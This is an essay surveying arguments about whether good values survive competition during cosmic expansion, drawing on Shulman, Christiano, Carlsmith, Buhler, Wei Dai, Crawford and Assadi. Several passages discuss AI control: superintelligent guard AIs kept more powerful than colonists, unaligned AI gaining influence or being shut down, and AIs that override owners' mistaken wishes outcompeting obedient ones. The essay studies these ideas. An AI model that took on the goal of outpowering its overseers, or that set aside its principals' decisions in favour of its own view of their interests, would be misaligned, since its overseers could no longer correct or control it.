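Carlsmith's remedy was to stop people from creating Locusts, or to keep Locusts too weak to matter, though he found the control this would require frightening. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a way to exercise that control across galaxies. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI that stayed more powerful than anyone in the colony it helped found. The AI would enforce property rights and rules against wasteful racing, and prevent attempts to destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. No ship could leave the colony without a copy of the AI. Each colony needs its own AI because news of a violation could take millions of years to reach another galaxy.

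Forethought, a research organisation, acknowledges that the plan has large drawbacks. Launches might have to wait until people had agreed on the rules, and a bad set of rules could become permanent. A flaw shared by all the guards would endanger every colony at once, but using many designs would make it more likely that one of them was faulty. The guards might also have to monitor every large industrial site. They could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had permanently separated the galaxies, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others, but nothing would then prevent a colony from creating suffering within its borders. Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only these narrow rules. It also says it is unclear how much racing would waste, so preventing suffering and the destruction of the universe are stronger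 reasons to accept these drawbacks than preventing that waste.

The plan works only if all colonists start from a place that has adopted it. Shulman's Locusts come from a separate civilization 10 light years away, and their probes would carry no guard, so a rule against racing would hold back only the Eudaimonians. When an audience member raised the same problem about aliens, Carlsmith agreed that a civilization that had restrained itself would lose to a fully grown power-seeking one or get caught in a wasteful arms race with it. But he suspects life is so rare that there may be nobody else within reach.

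Heavy burning alone would not end the near-parity that Shulman described. If both sides burned nine tenths of everything, they could still split the rest evenly, although the Eudaimonians' half would hold only a tenth as many happy lives. Parity would fail if colonists could turn whole stars into ships quickly enough to affect the frontier and the Eudaimonians stopped doing so while a lot of territory was still left to win. It would also fail if young colonies were easy to conquer, because Locusts could use each captured system to attack the next. Vacuum decay would be worse still, because a single Locust colony could use it to destroy everything within its reach.

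## Does the argument make a civilization's values matter more?

In Hanson's race, the first colonists' values hardly matter, because competition replaces those values with others. If Shulman is right, a civilization can keep the values it sets out with, whether good or bad, so those values largely determine what fills the universe.

Let p be the probability that a civilization starts out with good values, and s the probability that those values survive competition. The chance that its territory ends up full of happy lives is about p × s, so raising p by one percentage point raises that chance by s percentage points. In Hanson's race, s is close to zero, so better starting values make almost no difference. If s is close to 1, then on Bostrom's cautious figure for the Virgo Supercluster, raising p by one percentage point adds about 10²¹ to the expected number of happy people alive at a time.

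Shulman wrote in his post that if the Locusts were bound to win, nobody could do much to avert astronomical waste, but he did not conclude that choosing good values therefore matters more. He also left open how to choose them. When Siddharth asked about this, pointing out that the Singularity Institute, a research group, was still trying to work out how to build a "friendly AI", Shulman treated it as a separate problem.

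Much of that separate problem is what researchers now call alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Near-parity makes alignment more important, because an AI whose goal is to make paper clips can also expand first and make them later, and error correction protects a mistaken goal as well as a good one.

### Selection for patience

Five months after Shulman's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a more general version of the argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), disputing the common belief that evolution favours selfishness. A person who wants a universe full of happy people and a person who wants one full of copies of himself both need to survive, gather resources and defend themselves. If the altruist plans ahead, both will act in much the same way until it is time to use those resources. Christiano linked to "a similar discussion",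 which *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) identifies as Shulman's post.

History seems to show the opposite, and Christiano gave two reasons for that. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so those with immediate drives to multiply were the ones that spread. People also cannot pass their values on intact. Their children form their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, who gradually pull it back towards the values common among potential recruits. Machines that plan over long periods and copy their goals exactly would have neither limitation. Christiano argued that selection favours patience among such agents.

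To put numbers on Shulman's example from finance, suppose two investors both earn 5% a year, but one spends 4% of her fortune each year and the other spends 1%. After a century, the investor who spends less is about 19 times as rich as the other, and after five centuries more than two million times. Her fortune grows at the same rate whether she is saving for a hospital or a private army.

Christiano expected wishes about the near future to lose influence in this way, leaving people's wishes about the long run dominant. He thought those were mostly decent, and guessed that a compromise among them would be worse than his own values, by his own standards, by perhaps a factor of 10 and probably not by a factor of 1,000. He therefore cared less about spreading altruism than about preventing disruptions to civilization. This is nearly the reverse of the inference from Shulman, although both start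 from the claim that good values can compete. They differ over p, since someone who thinks good values are already likely to prevail has little to gain by promoting them.

A commenter asked why we should expect humans to build such patient, stable machines and give them altruistic values before evolution changed those values. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence and that he had not addressed this. He put the chance of people handling it well between 50% and 90%. The commenter also feared that machines with stable goals might be too inefficient to survive against AI systems built from jumbled rules of thumb.

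Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, accepts that competition may never eliminate altruism. But he expects altruism to remain a minority value, because corporations, governments and rich egoists can plan strategically too. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as an altruist. Tomasik also thinks much of today's altruism comes from emotions that competition could weed out. By default, he guesses that the balance between egoists and altruists will resemble the balance among powerful people today. If so, delay would preserve altruism without making it more common. For example, altruists who controlled 5% of the probes at launch would end up with about 5% of the territory.

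### Copying a rival's strategy

Six years later, Christiano (2019) applied the same reasoning to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He considered a world in which some AI systems have goals that humans do not share. He assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain flexible influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much. Flexible influence is influence that is useful for many different goals.

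Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans can divide into 99 coalitions, each as large as the AI's share, and each coalition can do whatever the AI does. On average, the humans will end up with 99% of the influence. They might do better by cooperating to shut the AI down.

In Shulman's argument, the Eudaimonians copy the Locusts' expansion and decide what to do with the stars afterwards. They can wait because a star can power either happy minds or paper clip factories. Humans would need AI systems to do the copying for them. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith compared this to parents hiring a security guard. The guard does the work, but the parents' love for their children determines what he protects. Carlsmith expects human workers to become hopelessly uncompetitive, but that alone would not make human values uncompetitive.

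Wei Dai objected in the comments that people would have to want the right things. Christiano had suggested counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. An unaligned AI that cared more about the future might then gain an advantage, but only once. Wei Dai replied that even a single advantage could lose much of the universe's potential value. If humans and unaligned AIs each controlled half of all resources, and the AIs invested everything in long-run influence while humans invested a tenth, humans would make only 1/11 of the total investment (about 9%). Christiano agreed that he was worried about people who do not understand or care about the long-term future, and about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

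Wei Dai also saw a tension between keeping an AI obedient and keeping it competitive. An AI that defers to its owners when they are mistaken will do worse than one that pursues what they would want on reflection. The owners of even a perfectly obedient AI could therefore fall behind rivals that make fewer mistakes.

### Values that cannot wait

The Eudaimonians can put off creating happiness because they lose almost nothing by waiting. Jim Buhler, who wrote a series of posts in 2023 about which values spread most easily through space, argued that preventing suffering is different. He found Shulman's considerations sensible but called the argument "far from unassailable".

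Buhler imagined two groups that both value happiness, only one of which also wants to avoid suffering. If expanding at full speed causes x units of suffering for every 10 units of happiness, only that group has a reason to slow down. It must decide how to avoid terrible conflicts before it meets a rival, and it must find out whether the programs that run its probes can suffer before it copies them by the billion. It also has more to fear from errors, because a small mistake in instructions for producing happiness might produce suffering instead.

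Stopping to think about these questions could matter far more than a slightly heavier payload. In Shulman's example, suppose the Eudaimonians wait T years before launching, while the Locusts, D light years away, launch at once. If all probes fly at almost the speed of light and each oasis goes to whoever arrives first, the Eudaimonians' share of the distant territory is

(1 − T/D) / 2.

If the gap is 10 light years, waiting five years cuts their share from a half to a quarter. If they wait 10 years, they will have launched nothing when the first Locusts arrive. A civilization with no close rivals could think for centuries and lose almost nothing, because the affectable universe shrinks slowly. Buhler's worry is therefore most serious when the competitors live close together, as factions of a single civilization do.

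Buhler thought selection within a civilization would be much stronger than selection between civilizations, unless someone fixed the civilization's values early. One reader doubted this because the people now competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat keener on expansion than the average person. Buhler answered that the selection he had in mind would begin only with a race into space. Another reader cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a society can keep gaining knowledge only if it is tolerant and open to criticism. Such a society might also improve morally, but industrial societies know far more than earlier ones and still raise animals in factory farms.

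Buhler was very uncertain how strong the effect would be. If it is strong, future colonists can probably be trusted to create happiness but not to prevent suffering, so he suggested that people who care about the long term should give more priority to preventing suffering now.

Carlsmith listed other handicaps that delay does not remove:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most competitive strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny.
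- Frail biological humans may need protection, which gives rivals something to threaten.
- A rival that doesn't care whether its values drift saves the resources needed to prevent it.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
- A reckless rival may gain by not stopping to reflect, even if it makes mistakes by its own standards.

He warned that a century of success for liberal societies is weak evidence about which political systems are most competitive. An audience member pointed out that some differences of this kind could also favour good values. Several of the handicaps would matter most before launch. A probe crossing empty space has nobody to deceive and carries no frail humans, but deception and human frailty may both affect the decision about who gets to build it.

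Wei Dai invented a game in which one side suffers for caring more about avoiding a disaster. At most one of two players, A and B, can win, and they value the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same choice, with a 60% chance of winning by pressing. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

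B's best move is to press, which is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, while passing is worth 1.5. A can foresee that if it passes, B will press, which gives A an expected 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A, but surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. B wins without risk because A would rather let B win than risk disaster. A cannot copy this strategy, because B gains nothing from A's victory and has no reason to surrender.

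The result depends on how much A values B's victory. If A valued it at less than 1.8, A would press the button. Eudaimonians who saw no value in a Locust universe would therefore not surrender, even at a 40% risk of losing everything. The handicap affects altruists whose rivals want something fairly good, and in this game they never give up more than 40% of the value of winning by surrendering. Greenblatt replied to Wei Dai that if people solve alignment, those who care mainly about long-run resources will compete for a nearly fixed total, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay.

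### Would the payload be happiness?

Civilizations might also keep their values perfectly and still choose a bad payload. The commenter on Shulman's post who had worried about defence asked whether the probes themselves might suffer. If every probe that ran out of energy felt as if it were starving, the expansion could cause more misery than happiness. Later, people might build private paradises that included simulated wildlife, or characters who really suffered for someone's entertainment. The commenter had found most people frustratingly indifferent to suffering caused so indirectly.

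Shulman answered that probes consist mostly of engines, fuel, shielding and machinery, with little room for computation. Even if their control programs felt as bad as possible, a civilization that later devoted its resources to happiness would create enough to far outweigh that suffering. He also expected people to make up for suffering in their entertainment if they could do so cheaply, much as they buy carbon offsets or once bought Catholic indulgences. A passionate minority could pay for hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. The simulated characters in the entertainment could also be actors who enjoyed pretending to be in pain.

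Offsetting the suffering could take little energy because nobody designs entertainment to produce as much suffering as possible. If a given amount of energy creates 1,000 times as much happiness in hedonium as it creates suffering in a game, players can offset the suffering by spending a thousandth as much energy on hedonium as on the game. The commenter partly changed their mind, and gave more weight to the possibility of having been "at least somewhat too pessimistic". Shulman assumed that descendants of humans would be in charge and that present trends against cruelty would continue. His reply also works only for people who think happiness in one being can make up for suffering in another.

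Indifference could waste more of the future's potential value than cruelty. Christiano suspected in 2013 that altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create as many happy people as possible, and they might fill most of their territory with automation that feels nothing. If he was right, a future in which altruists controlled 1% of the resources would have less than 2% of the value they could have created with all of them. Doubling the altruists' share would raise the total value by about half or more.

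### Choosing before the race

If so much depends on who controls the probes at launch, patience may help the wrong people. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, criticizes Christiano for assuming that people who care strongly about the distant future will mostly want good things. Religious and political fanatics care about it too. Crawford models the spread of each group's values with the replicator equation:

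dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is the group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which its values spread, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. Any group whose values spread faster than average increases its share.

If patient altruists start at 1% of the population and their values spread 50% faster each year than those of people who care only about the short term, the altruists make up about 10% after five years and 60% after ten. Crawford then adds a third group, fanatics, who start at 0.2% and spread 20% faster than the altruists. The altruists' share rises to just over 20% after about eight years, when the fanatics already make up half the population. By the twentieth year, the altruists are down to about 1%.

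These results follow from the growth rates Crawford chose, and he concedes that no fanatical group is likely to stay ahead permanently. He argues only that nobody can be confident the altruists will stay ahead either. Fanatics recruit well in times of fear and crisis, and they may seize power while more careful people hesitate. Leaders with short-term aims can also shape institutions that last. Even if altruists gained control, they might fail to give an AI the values they intended. These points are consistent with Shulman's argument because his Eudaimonians already hold good values when the race begins.

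Competition could also change everyone's values before anyone makes a choice. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi compares this with the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farming societies won the fights over territory, even though no one chose that outcome for humanity. Competition might change digital minds in a similar way if employers kept copying the most productive ones. The minds could come to enjoy their work more or fear failure more, and Bostrom has suggested that they might even stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them compete. If someone later stopped the competition, the minds left to choose the future would already have different values.

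Assadi, who credits Shulman with the earliest argument he knows of for competing first and pursuing other values later, names three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If the future is bound to escape human choice without any of them, the probability that it does so is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defence),

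where each later probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. To get this minimum below 1%, someone who thought all three conditions equally likely would have to give each about a 78% chance. Assadi does not say how likely they are, but he thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule out a future that nobody chose.

A strong defensive advantage would let Shulman's patient altruists stop competing and start creating happiness, but it would come too late if competition had already changed what they wanted. A world government could act sooner, but Assadi warns that it might also become a global tyranny, with no outside rivals to expose its failures. If that tyranny then sent out probes, near-parity would protect its values just as well as anyone else's.
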